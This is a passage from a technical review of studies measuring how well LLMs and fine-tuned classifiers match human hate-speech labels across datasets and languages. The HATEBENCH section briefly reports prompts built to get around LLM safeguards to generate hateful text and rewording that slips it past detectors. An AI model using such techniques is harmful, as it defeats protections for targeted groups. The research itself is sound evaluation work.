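or 2.5 percentage points. The detector's accuracy on a much larger collection, gathered in the same way, would probably lie between 77.5% and 82.5%.

The margin of error is wider in smaller tests. For a model that labels 95% of 150 comments correctly, it is about 3.5 points. The formula also becomes less reliable near 100%, because it treats errors in both directions as equally likely. The Wilson interval, which corrects for this, runs from about 90% to 97.5%. Results for a single characteristic are even less certain. If a model finds 80% of the 53 comments that attack people for a disability, the margin is 11 points, so ETHOS can reveal only large differences in how well a model detects attacks on different groups.

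These margins account only for chance in which comments were chosen, not for wrong labels or differences between ETHOS and the comments a platform receives.

### From fine-tuned classifiers to GPT-3

Mollas and colleagues tested their classifiers by cross-validation. They split the 998 comments into parts, trained on all but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Most word-count methods were 64% to 67% accurate, and one was 48% accurate. BERT and DistilBERT, both fine-tuned on ETHOS, reached 80.0% and 80.4%. The difference is about four comments, which is far too small to show that one is better.

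Predicting all the other labels was harder. On the file of hateful comments, the best neural network got about 90% of the individual labels right, but it got all eight right for only 48% of the comments.

Chiu and colleagues ran an early test of an LLM on ETHOS, using GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They selected 60 racist and 60 sexist comments with scores of at least 0.5, and drew 120 comments that were not hate speech. For the zero-shot test, they used half of these comments, asked whether each was racist (or, in a separate run, sexist), and repeated every question 100 times at a temperature of 0.3. GPT-3 was right 58% of the time on racism, 55% on sexism and 56% overall. With one example in the prompt, its accuracy was 55%.

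Half of the comments in each run were hateful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Repeating the questions shows how much GPT-3's answers vary, but it doesn't add comments. With 120 comments, the margin of error is about 9 points, so neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

Three examples covering one type of hate speech, such as two sexist comments and one harmless one, raised the accuracy to 67%. The paper's abstract reports accuracies of 55% to 67% for zero- and one-shot prompts, but its tables list the 67% under this few-shot test. GPT-3 did best, with an accuracy of 83% for racism and 85% for sexism, when the prompt contained one racist, one sexist and one harmless example and the model could answer with any of the three categories.

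The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. This last test had twice as many harmless comments as racist ones, and twice as many as sexist ones, so always answering "neither" would score 67% in each category. The scoring was also lenient, because calling a harmless comment racist counted as an error for racism but as a correct answer for sexism. GPT-3 put only 65% of all comments in the right one of the three categories, compared with 50% for always answering "neither". Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published precision and recall, is about 86% for racism and 83% for sexism, well above the earlier tests.

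Without an instruction to choose one of the three categories, GPT-3 produced 143 different answers, including "hippie", "grammar" and "not a troll". Adding the instruction almost eliminated answers outside the categories and raised the share of correct categories to 71%, but GPT-3 then found only 50% of the sexist comments, down from 79%. Accuracy also varied with the choice of the three examples. Across ten sets of examples, without the instruction, accuracy on racism ranged from 72% to 91%.

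Chiu and colleagues also disguised offensive words in 61 comments with misspellings, asterisks or numbers. This changed GPT-3's answer on only six comments, two of them to "racist". But GPT-3's accuracy without examples in the prompt was close to chance, so the test is little evidence of how the same disguises would affect a competent detector.

GLM-130B, an open English and Chinese model from 2022, performed better on race and gender subsets taken from the same work. Its F1 was 69% without examples, 79% with one and 80% with several. The score without examples is only slightly above the 67% that a program gets by answering "yes" to every comment when half of the comments are hateful.

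### Four LLMs with invented identities

In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs relabel all of ETHOS. Each prompt gave the model an identity, such as "You are an annotator with gender FEMALE", and then asked it to label the text as hateful or not hateful, without an explanation. The researchers compared Asian, Black, Muslim and female identities with their negations ("not Asian" and so on). They also compared annotators who had a mental or physical disability with annotators who had none.

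GPT-4o matched the ETHOS labels on 85 to 87% of comments, depending on the identity, and Llama-3.1 on 83 to 86%. GPT-3.5 matched them on 72 to 81% and Gemma-2 on 73 to 79%. With a one-line instruction and no examples, GPT-4o did better than a classifier fine-tuned on ETHOS.

When Das and colleagues changed only the identity, between 2% and 9% of the labels changed, which they take as evidence of annotator bias in the models. How serious it is depends on the direction of the changes, which one can work out from their figures. For GPT-4o, about 26 of the 998 labels differed between the Black and the "not Black" annotator. The Black annotator matched ETHOS on about 14 of these and the other on about 12, as one would expect if the identity added only noise. For GPT-3.5, about 63 labels differed between the Muslim and the "not Muslim" annotator. The Muslim annotator matched ETHOS on about 56 of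 these and the other on about 7, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

The identity clearly influenced GPT-3.5 but had little consistent effect on GPT-4o's accuracy. Das and colleagues suggest that choosing the right identity could reduce bias, and they link the most accurate identities to the most frequent words in each dataset. For GPT-4o, there is hardly any difference in accuracy to explain. The paper also describes some results as if members of these groups had judged the comments, but every label came from a model given a short description of an identity. The experiment shows how models respond to such descriptions and is not evidence of how Black, Muslim or disabled people read the same comments.

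### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *From Errors to Rules*, Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 698 comments from ETHOS and used the other 300 to develop and select prompts. Average accuracy over five runs ranged from 63% to 88%, depending on how they produced the prompt. Twenty labelled examples were enough to reach 85 to 86% accuracy. The two best methods, which search automatically for better prompts, reached 88.1% and 88.4%. The margin of error with 698 comments is about 2.4 points, so the difference between these two methods is not practically meaningful.

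One of these searches began with a prompt that scored 68%, but that score is a poor measure of what Claude considers hate speech. The prompt only told the model to choose one of the permitted labels, which for ETHOS were apparently "True" and "False", so Claude would have had to guess that the question was about hate speech.

The search that reached 88.1% shows the model its own errors and has it write rules to prevent them. The first rule for ETHOS was that a comment counts as hate speech only if it both targets people for their identity and dehumanises or threatens them. Later rules added that occupation and economic status are not protected characteristics, and that dismissing a medical condition in the abstract is different from attacking people who have it. ETHOS labels "Holy shit! Kill them all!" as not hateful, presumably because it names no group, and the rules led Claude to the same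 answer.

The first rule is stricter than the definition in the ETHOS paper, under which an insult based on a protected characteristic is enough. The rule fits the workers' votes well, which suggests that they used a narrower idea of hate speech than the paper's definition. The comment about the unpunctual neighbours would not count as hate speech under the rule, because it neither dehumanises nor threatens anyone. The prompt also led Claude to miss some gendered slurs by treating them as mere profanity. Cui and colleagues note that a dataset with different annotation guidelines might need different rules.

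Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Across eight datasets, only one of which concerns hate speech, Cui and colleagues found 162 texts on which three methods gave the same answer in all five runs and that answer disagreed with the label. After reading the texts, they judged most to be clear labelling errors and the rest ambiguous. These texts make up 4.6% of all the test data, but the share for ETHOS alone could be quite different. All three methods also used the same model, Claude, so some of the unanimous answers could be mistakes that it makes regardless of the prompt.

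*ELPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores on ETHOS, with an F1 of 93.0% for a simple hand-written prompt and 98.4% after an automatic search. These scores can't be ranked against the accuracies for Claude, because F1 and accuracy are different measures and results also depend heavily on which comments are in the test. For instance, leaving out comments on which the workers were divided would raise almost any model's score.

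The 98.4% may also overstate the model's skill, since it is higher than the 94 to 95% of comments on which a typical worker matched the majority. The test comments may have been easier than average, the method may have adapted to the test labels, or the model may have seen the labels before. The published procedure does in fact use the test labels, to choose how much weight each prompt gets when several prompts vote on a comment. That weighting can't explain much by itself, since Zhang and colleagues got 98.3% with equal weights.

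The table below leaves out ELPO and compares the main accuracies with those of a program that always gives the same answer.

| Tested by | Model and method | Comments | Accuracy | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mollas and colleagues | DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 998 | 80% | 57% |
| Chiu and colleagues | GPT-3, no examples | 120, on race or gender | 56% | 50% |
| Chiu and colleagues | GPT-3, three mixed examples | 240, scored separately for race and gender | 83–85% | 67% |
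| Das and colleagues | GPT-4o, invented identity, no examples | 998 | 85–87% | 57% |
| Cui and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 examples | 698 | 85–86% | 57% |
| Cui and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, best prompts found by search | 698 | 88% | 57% |

Accuracy rose steeply between GPT-3 and GPT-4o but hardly at all after that. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model given labelled examples or a specially developed prompt, did only slightly better than GPT-4o did with a one-line instruction. Both scored about 7 points below the typical worker. The models' limitations may explain part of this gap, but some of it probably comes from errors in the labels and from close votes that could easily have gone the other way.

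### Could the models have seen the answers?

The ETHOS labels have been on the software site GitHub since 2021 at the latest, and several papers print comments from the dataset with their labels. A model trained on web text may have been trained on some of these labels. If so, its score partly reflects memorised labels rather than its ability to classify comments, a problem known as contamination. The comments were on YouTube and Reddit before anyone labelled them, so a model may also have been trained on them without labels, but that would do little to help it predict how five workers voted.

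The original GPT-3 came out shortly before the first version of the ETHOS paper, so it almost certainly wasn't trained on the labels. Later models might have been, so their higher scores could be due to greater ability, contamination, or both.

Das and colleagues ran the same prompts on 3,003 tweets that they had collected and labelled themselves, which partly checks whether the models had seen the ETHOS labels. GPT-4o's accuracy was 68 to 76% on these tweets, against 85 to 87% on ETHOS. Llama-3.1's also fell, to between 55% and 81%. These two models did best on ETHOS and lost the most accuracy on the new tweets, as might happen if they had seen the ETHOS labels. But the new labels also follow a different standard. The three students who made them called 69% of the tweets hateful, including a complaint that a post was "retarded", which attacks a post rather than a group. A model could do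 worse on these tweets simply because it applies a different standard.

Claude's results make it unlikely that it had memorised the whole dataset. Even with the best prompts, it mislabelled about one comment in eight, which a model that had memorised the labels would not be expected to do. It may still have memorised some of them, or learned roughly what the ETHOS workers counted as hate speech.

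A more direct test would give a model the first half of an ETHOS comment and check whether it completes the comment word for word. A match would show that it had memorised the comment, though not necessarily the label. The most convincing test would be to collect new comments in the same way, have five workers vote on each, and compare the model's accuracy on the old and new sets. Without that comparison, the scores of models trained after the labels became public are best read as upper limits on their accuracy on similar new comments.

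## Does the agreement hold on other datasets and in other languages?

Recent LLMs match the majority human label on 85 to 88% of ETHOS comments. On other datasets, agreement ranges from barely above chance to about the level between two people. Part of that variation comes from the model, and much of the rest comes from the texts and from how researchers count posts that are offensive but not hateful.

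### A wide gap

Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, compared human annotators with three small models: the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a DeepSeek model of the same size, and Mistral and NVIDIA's Nemo. All three models were compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The prompt asked for "True" if a message contained hate speech and "False" otherwise, without a definition or examples, and the software blocked every other answer. The posts came from the Spanish dataset DETESTS and the English datasets HateXplain and MHS. Each post had three annotators, and about 26 to 29% of the posts were hateful.

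Nemo's kappa with the human majority was between 0.30 and 0.34, while Llama's and DeepSeek's were at most 0.05. Each annotator's kappa with the other two averaged 0.84 on DETESTS, 0.47 on HateXplain and 0.48 on MHS. When Nemo was also compared with two annotators instead of the majority of three, its kappa was only 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22 on the same datasets.

The results for Llama and DeepSeek need checking because they don't fit the published error counts for HateXplain. About 5,930 of the 20,109 posts are hateful. Llama missed 2,794 of these and wrongly flagged 691 others. If the counts cover the whole dataset, Llama's kappa should be about 0.53 rather than the reported 0.03, and DeepSeek's should be about 0.55. Nemo missed 620 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 7,175 others. This gives a kappa of about 0.30, close to the reported 0.34, so Nemo's result is more reliable evidence of a gap.

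Piot and colleagues also tested whether these models' labels could at least be used to rank classifiers as human labels do. They simulated classifiers by flipping a random share of the human labels, then ranked the classifiers by F1, once against the human labels and once against a model's labels. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was about 0.95 or higher for Nemo on all three datasets. For DeepSeek on MHS it was −0.75, so the ranking was mostly reversed.

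The good result for Nemo is less impressive than it looks, because random errors almost guarantee it. Suppose a model's labels match the human labels on a share *a* of posts, and a simulated classifier gets a random share *p* wrong. On average, the classifier matches the model's labels on a share

*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p* = *a* − *p*(2*a* − 1)

of posts. This falls as *p* rises whenever *a* is above 0.5. With *a* = 0.61, roughly Nemo's accuracy on HateXplain, a classifier with 10% errors scores 59% and one with 30% errors scores 54%, so the better one still wins. (F1 follows a more complicated formula.) Real classifiers don't make random errors. One that flags all swearing would look better than it should if the model providing the labels did the same.

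### A narrow gap

Paschalides and colleagues also used HateXplain in their October 2026 comparison of decision models and LLMs, but they tested two recent commercial LLMs and gave them a definition. GPT-6 Sol found 78% of the hateful posts, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful. GPT-5.6 Luna found 94%, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. These figures are enough to calculate kappa and compare it with the results of Piot and colleagues.

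| Raters compared on HateXplain | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.51 |
| Nemo and the human majority | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and the human majority | about 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Sol and the human majority | about 0.55 |

GPT-6 Sol agreed with the majority about as well as two annotators agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the models, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's vote and therefore easier to match. Paschalides and colleagues also left out posts on which the annotators had no majority among three labels. These advantages are probably too small to explain the gap between Nemo and Sol. But Luna did only a little better than Nemo, so recent commercial models don't always agree closely with annotators.

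Agreement was higher still in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility in online discussions of AI. GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the eight LLMs tested, reached a kappa of 0.72 on 766 human-labelled posts. Only 112 of the posts (14.6%) were toxic, so the kappa is imprecise. The task was also easier in one respect, because toxicity is broader than hate speech and the model didn't have to decide whether an insult was about a protected characteristic.

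### Model size, forced answers and definitions

Larger models often do better when other things are similar. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism, 17% of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. With a prompt that guided the model through several reasoning steps, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did best, with an F1 of 0.66. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.58, and an 8-billion-parameter one reached about 0.49 in a slightly different test.

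Larger models don't always do better, though. On MHS, Paschalides and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.80 from Decider, which has only 2 billion parameters, and 0.68 from GPT-6 Sol, but Decider did much worse than Sol on the other three datasets. Model size can't explain kappas near zero either, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.86 on Spanish test sentences in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025), with a prompt that simply asked whether the text was hateful.

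Forcing a one-word answer may have hurt some of the small models. The DeepSeek model had been trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, but the one-word limit left it no room to reason. Paschalides and colleagues saw a similar failure in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model when they read only the probabilities of the permitted answers. The model labelled almost every MHS comment as hate speech and scored a macro-F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.43 for always answering "not hate". But GPT-6 Sol also had to answer in a fixed format without an explanation, and Nemo had the same one-word limit as DeepSeek. The format seems to hurt models most when they already handle the question badly.

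The missing definition is a weaker explanation. Paschalides and colleagues tested six configurations of decision models, plus the policy-reading model CoPE, on four datasets with and without each dataset's definition. Across the 28 comparisons, the definition significantly improved macro-F1 in 8, lowered it in 8 and made no clear difference in 12. It still changed many labels, up to 28%. For example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answer on 21% of the texts in Dynamic, from wrong to right on 7% of all texts and from right to wrong on 14%. Even CoPE agreed less with the human labels on three of the four datasets when it had the definition.

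These results don't show that definitions are useless. The annotators may not have followed the definition closely, in which case a model that does follow it will disagree with them. For HateXplain, the definition was a substitute taken from another paper. Paschalides and colleagues also did not run the two commercial LLMs without definitions, so we can't tell from their results how much a definition helps a stronger model.

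### Offensive posts and missing context

HateXplain labels posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. For their two-way tests, Piot et al. and Paschalides et al. both counted "offensive" posts as "not hate". This is consistent with a definition based on protected characteristics, but a model can then be marked wrong for flagging posts that people also found abusive.

Most of GPT-6 Sol's false positives were probably posts that annotators had called offensive. In a separate run with all three labels, Sol called 42% of the 548 offensive posts hate speech, or about 230 posts. In the two-way run, it wrongly flagged about 260 posts in total. If it treated offensive posts similarly in both runs, they made up nearly nine in ten of its false positives. Leaving them out of the test would raise its kappa from about 0.55 to about 0.75. Nemo wrongly flagged 7,175 posts, but the full dataset contains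 only about 5,500 that a majority of annotators called offensive, so it must have flagged many normal posts as well.

Missing context causes models both to flag harmless posts and to miss hateful ones. Patel and colleagues found that the models flagged quoted text, news-style reports and neutral or critical opinions because they contained stereotypes or offensive terms. The models also flagged a misspelling of "likes" and a personal name because both resembled an antisemitic slur. A reader can usually recognise a misspelling from the rest of the sentence, but may need the surrounding conversation to understand why something was quoted. Annotators who see only the text have the same difficulty, so missing context also lowers agreement between them. It widens the gap between people and models only if people know more about the post or make better use of the information they have.

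### Test sentences and real posts

GPT-6 Sol agreed with human labels more closely on texts that people wrote to test classifiers than on social media posts. With the datasets' definitions, its macro-F1 was 0.98 on HateCheck and 0.90 on Dynamic, which contain the test texts, and 0.78 on HateXplain and 0.68 on MHS, which contain the posts.

Dynamic's texts are meant to fool classifiers, but their writers had a label in mind and usually made it possible for a careful reader to work out, which helps explain why Sol did so well on them. Ordinary online posts aren't written with a label in mind and can be vague, careless or unintelligible to outsiders. Röttger and colleagues also removed the HateCheck cases on which annotators disagreed. A high score on HateCheck is good evidence that a model can recognise negation or a quoted slur in a clear sentence, but weak evidence that it will agree with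 people about an unclear post.

Fine-tuned classifiers show how different the two kinds of text are. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT on one dataset at a time. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on new texts from its training dataset. When trained on MHS, it scored only 0.43 on Dynamic and 0.27 on HateCheck, and training on HateXplain gave similarly poor results. Only the version trained on Dynamic transferred well, scoring 0.85 on HateCheck. The datasets also differ in their definitions and annotators, so one can't attribute the whole drop to the texts.

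### When hate speech is rare

Even datasets of real posts usually contain a far higher proportion of hate speech than a platform does. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time.

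At this base rate, even a small false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. If a detector finds 90% of the hate speech and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, about 95% of its flags are correct in a collection with 30% hate speech, but only about 12% are correct in one with 0.29%. Its kappa falls from 0.89 to 0.20.

Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without examples and found that it detected much of the hate speech, but only with very low precision. The same was true of Perspective API and the open classifiers. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifier in each language scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech, or depended on context or unusual spelling.

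The classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at labelling them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A reviewer who read the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets in a sample of 100,000 would find roughly 145 hateful ones, or about one in 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. People also found the task hard. In one part of the data, at least two of the three annotators called 254 tweets hateful, but all three agreed on only 103 of them.

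A detector with good benchmark scores can fail on a platform because few of the posts there are hateful. This doesn't explain the difference between Nemo and GPT-6 Sol, because hateful posts made up about 30% of the texts in both tests on HateXplain.

### Implicit hate

Implicit hate expresses hostility through stereotypes, irony or code words, without slurs or open abuse. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a paper on detecting it, gives the example of a comment that a woman's quick promotion must mean she knows how to communicate with male bosses. The insult depends on the reader supplying the stereotype that women advance by sleeping with their superiors. Another example praises someone's skilful movements as what one would expect "from a cotton picker". To understand it, a reader has to know the history of slavery in the United States and guess that the target is Black.

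Such comments give simple classifiers few cues, because the individual words are mostly harmless. LLMs have learned many of the stereotypes but don't always apply them. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o often misread hate speech disguised as metaphor, and other work in which telling a model who the target was substantially improved its results. This improvement makes sense, since implicit comments often leave out the target.

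A model can also read too much into a comment. Patel and colleagues cite research that found LLMs oversensitive to implicit hate and badly calibrated. A prompt that tells the model to look for hidden hostility will probably push it towards the harsher reading of the comment about the unpunctual neighbours.

The usual datasets make this hard to measure. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), Latent Hatred contains 22,056 tweets from the accounts of US extremist groups, of which 6,346 are implicit hate. Each implicit tweet comes with a written statement of what it implies. A tweet from such an account may look innocent if the model isn't given the account's name. ToxiGen is much larger, with about 274,000 statements on 13 minority groups, but a language model wrote them, so they may not resemble the hints people use with each other.

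### Hate written by language models

Detectors trained on human posts might fail on hateful text that a language model wrote. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HATEBENCH*. They asked six LLMs for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups, sometimes with prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards. They labelled 7,838 of the results by hand (46% as hate speech) and ran eight existing detectors on them: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and six open classifiers.

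Most detectors did better on this machine-written material than on human posts. The best, an open classifier called TweetHate, had a macro-F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.74 on posts from MHS. OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.85 and 0.63. The prompts named a group and asked for a particular attitude towards it, so the generated texts probably had a clearer target and message than most comments on social media. The higher scores therefore don't mean that hate speech is easier to recognise when a machine writes it.

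Text from GPT-4 was harder to classify than text from GPT-3.5. Perspective's score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 and the OpenAI endpoint's from 0.91 to 0.66, while TweetHate's hardly changed. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors become less effective as LLMs improve. However, much of the drop came from false positives. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless samples, against 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective correctly labeled only 46% of GPT-4's harmless samples as harmless, down from 82%. Perspective had trouble with statements that used swear words to praise a group, much as detectors struggle with offensive posts written by humans.

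*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and largely confirmed the detection results. TweetHate was again the best detector on the original samples, and human posts were again harder to classify. Scores on human posts were mostly lower than in the first study, possibly because the second study used different thresholds for flagging a text. Both teams also found that deliberate rewording can get hateful text past detectors.

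In the follow-up, Becker and colleagues generated new samples with the same prompts, but GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, produced no hate speech. These models' samples can be used only to check a detector for false positives, so we can't tell from them whether hate speech from the newest models is harder to detect. The refusals show only that these prompts no longer work on these models. A small Mistral model wrote 1,253 hateful samples from the same 1,836 requests.

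Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label their new samples, after checking it against the human labels in the original set. It gave the same label for 86% of the samples, which works out to a kappa of about 0.73 for hate speech against everything else. It flagged 748 samples that people had labelled harmless and missed 270 that they had labelled hateful. Agreement was much closer than for Nemo or GPT-6 Sol on HateXplain, but the text was probably less ambiguous.

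### Languages other than English

*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* compares prompting with fine-tuning in eight languages. The researchers prompted four open multilingual LLMs, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and fine-tuned two smaller multilingual models separately on each language's dataset. They tested all of them on posts from those datasets and, except in Turkish, on translated and adapted versions of HateCheck. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each approach, in per cent.

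| Language | Real posts: fine-tuned | Real posts: prompted | Test sentences: fine-tuned | Test sentences: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 83 | 69 | 68 | 87 |
| Portuguese | 73 | 74 | 59 | 87 |
| Hindi | 59 | 55 | 25 | 66 |
| Arabic | 70 | 71 | 25 | 72 |
| French | 52 | 56 | 27 | 85 |
| Italian | 80 | 77 | 54 | 84 |
| German | 80 | 78 | 74 | 90 |
| Turkish | 93 | 82 | – | – |

Fine-tuning did better than prompting on real posts in five of the eight languages, and the two were nearly equal in Portuguese and Arabic. The table probably overstates how well prompting works, since each prompting figure is the best of many combinations of model and prompt. The German "real posts" come from a dataset that people built to be difficult for classifiers.

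On the test sentences, prompting scored higher than fine-tuning in every language, often by a huge margin. The fine-tuned classifiers scored close to 24% in Hindi, Arabic and French. A program that answered "not hate" to every sentence would get the same score if about 69% of the sentences were hateful, as in the English HateCheck. These classifiers were trained on collections in which only 11 to 23% of posts were hateful, and they apparently almost never flagged the test sentences. They had learned to reproduce the labels of one dataset, and little of what they learned carried over to other texts.

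Which method is better also depends on how many labelled posts are available. Prompting was competitive with a fine-tuned classifier until the classifier had 100 to 200 training examples in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. With more examples, fine-tuning generally performed better. The LLMs in this study were small and date from 2024 or earlier, so these thresholds would probably be higher with current models.

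Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, are more pessimistic. They tested 17 LLMs on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them labeled hateful. Several models had F1 scores below 45%, and Hasan and colleagues judged none of them to be a human-like annotator. They also found that larger models were not reliably better. But the larger models were sometimes older (GPT-3.5, for example, is older than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

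The low scores partly reflect the task. The models had to choose between six labels, including "Offensive", "Harmful" and "Violence", which overlap. Scores rose when Hasan and colleagues reduced the number of labels, and removing "Offensive" helped most. Some comments would not count as hate speech under a definition based on protected characteristics. For example, one comment labelled "Violence" demands that a named man be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the Bangladesh Cricket Board. The standard for a human-like annotator was also strict. It required a kappa of at least 0.85 with the human labels, while pairs of annotators reached only about 0.5 on HateXplain and MHS. The study had no matching test in English, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from Bangla.

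Tonneau and colleagues provide a better comparison between languages, because they applied one policy to tweets from the same day in all eight. The models did particularly badly in the non-European languages, which included Arabic and Indonesian. A shortage of training text may be one reason, but it can't be the only one, since the models also did worse in English than in several other European languages.

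## Whose label counts when annotators disagree?

Two annotators who label the same posts from HateXplain or MHS typically reach a kappa of only about 0.5. On many posts, a model that agrees with one careful annotator will therefore disagree with another. How much this matters depends on why the annotators disagree.

### Slips, unclear instructions and real differences

Some disagreement comes from slips, where an annotator misreads a word or clicks the wrong button and would change the label on a second look. Some comes from unclear instructions. If the guidelines don't mention jokes about nationalities, for example, annotators have to make up their own rules, which differ. The rest is real disagreement, which can persist between careful readers who accept the same definition, as with the comment about the unpunctual neighbours.

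Extra votes help with careless errors and better guidelines help with gaps in the instructions, but real differences in judgment remain. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) lists eight kinds of evidence that people weigh, including the speaker, the target, the context, the intention and the effect. An annotator who sees only the text has to guess most of these.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured how much instructions affect annotators' labels. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset.

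| Instructions | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In the group that gave personal opinions, chance alone would produce agreement of about 67%. Annotators who received a short definition agreed no more than this group did, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but that doesn't mean the other groups were merely confused, because people can apply a rule they don't believe in. A high kappa is evidence that annotators used the same standard, but little evidence that they would have chosen it.

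*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts with labels from five countries. The countries' majority labels differed on 692 posts. Two of the researchers read 400 of these to find out why. They attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, mainly sarcasm, and 38% to subjectivity, such as strong opinions on a divisive topic or different tolerance for swearing. They attributed the rest to careless labels and missing information. Careless labels are probably more common among individual votes, because a majority of five cancels many of them out. The two researchers agreed only moderately on the causes at first, with a kappa of 0.56.

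### Beliefs, identity and country

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five merely contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with ratings of offensiveness, which corresponds to about 26% of the variation between annotators. Black participants rated these posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but this difference accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The correlation with beliefs is partly circular, though. The scale measures, among other things,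 whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Anyone who agrees with that post will score high on the scale and rate the post as harmless.

A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found associations in the same direction. It also found that, for anti-Black posts, Perspective API's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. Both correlations are weak and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only tentative evidence that Perspective reflected the first group's judgement more closely.

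MHS records who labelled each comment. Its labels came from 11,143 annotators in the United States, as Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) compared the majority labels of different groups of these annotators. Kappa was 0.65 between men and women, 0.76 between white and Black annotators, and 0.81 between the most liberal and the most conservative.

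These comparisons are weak evidence that gender divides annotators more than politics, because the political majorities probably rest on many more labels per comment. MHS has fewer than four labels per comment on average, so the "majority" of women on an ordinary comment may be one or two people. The political comparison covers only 96 comments, probably including many of the 70 or so reference comments that more than 200 people labelled. Majorities drawn from that many people are much steadier.

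Whether a comment targets an annotator's own group also affects agreement, but the direction differs by group. Black annotators agreed with everyone else more closely on comments about Black people (a kappa of 0.67) than on other comments (0.47). Women agreed with everyone else less closely on comments about women (0.37) than on other comments (0.53), and men also agreed less closely on comments about men.

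For CREHate, five annotators in each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post. All five national majorities agreed on 56% of posts, and most of the disagreement on the rest would exist without any difference between countries. When Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 votes on each post, the groups' majorities disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with an average of 21% for pairs of countries. Nationality clearly has an effect, since the 19% figure hardly varied between draws, but on average it adds only about two percentage points.

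The difference is larger for some pairs of countries. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26% of posts, while Australia and Britain disagreed on only 16%, less than random groups did. Part of Singapore's disagreement with other countries may come from recruitment, because only its annotators came from the platform Tictag. Annotators within Singapore and within South Africa also agreed least with one another, which makes those countries' majority labels less stable.

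Most English datasets don't allow such comparisons. Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 75 datasets and found that the English ones mostly contain posts by American and British authors and systematically lack information on where the annotators come from.

### What a majority vote discards

Suppose three of five annotators consider the comment about the neighbours hate speech, and all five say the same of a comment that calls for killing an ethnic group. As with the ETHOS labels, a majority vote labels both comments "hate" and hides that the first was one vote away from "not hate".

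The first label is also unreliable. If 60% of all possible annotators would call the comment hate speech, a new panel of five would reach the opposite verdict about 32% of the time. If 95% would, this would happen about once in 860 panels. Even a model that always predicted the population's majority view would therefore be scored as wrong on about a third of comments like the first.

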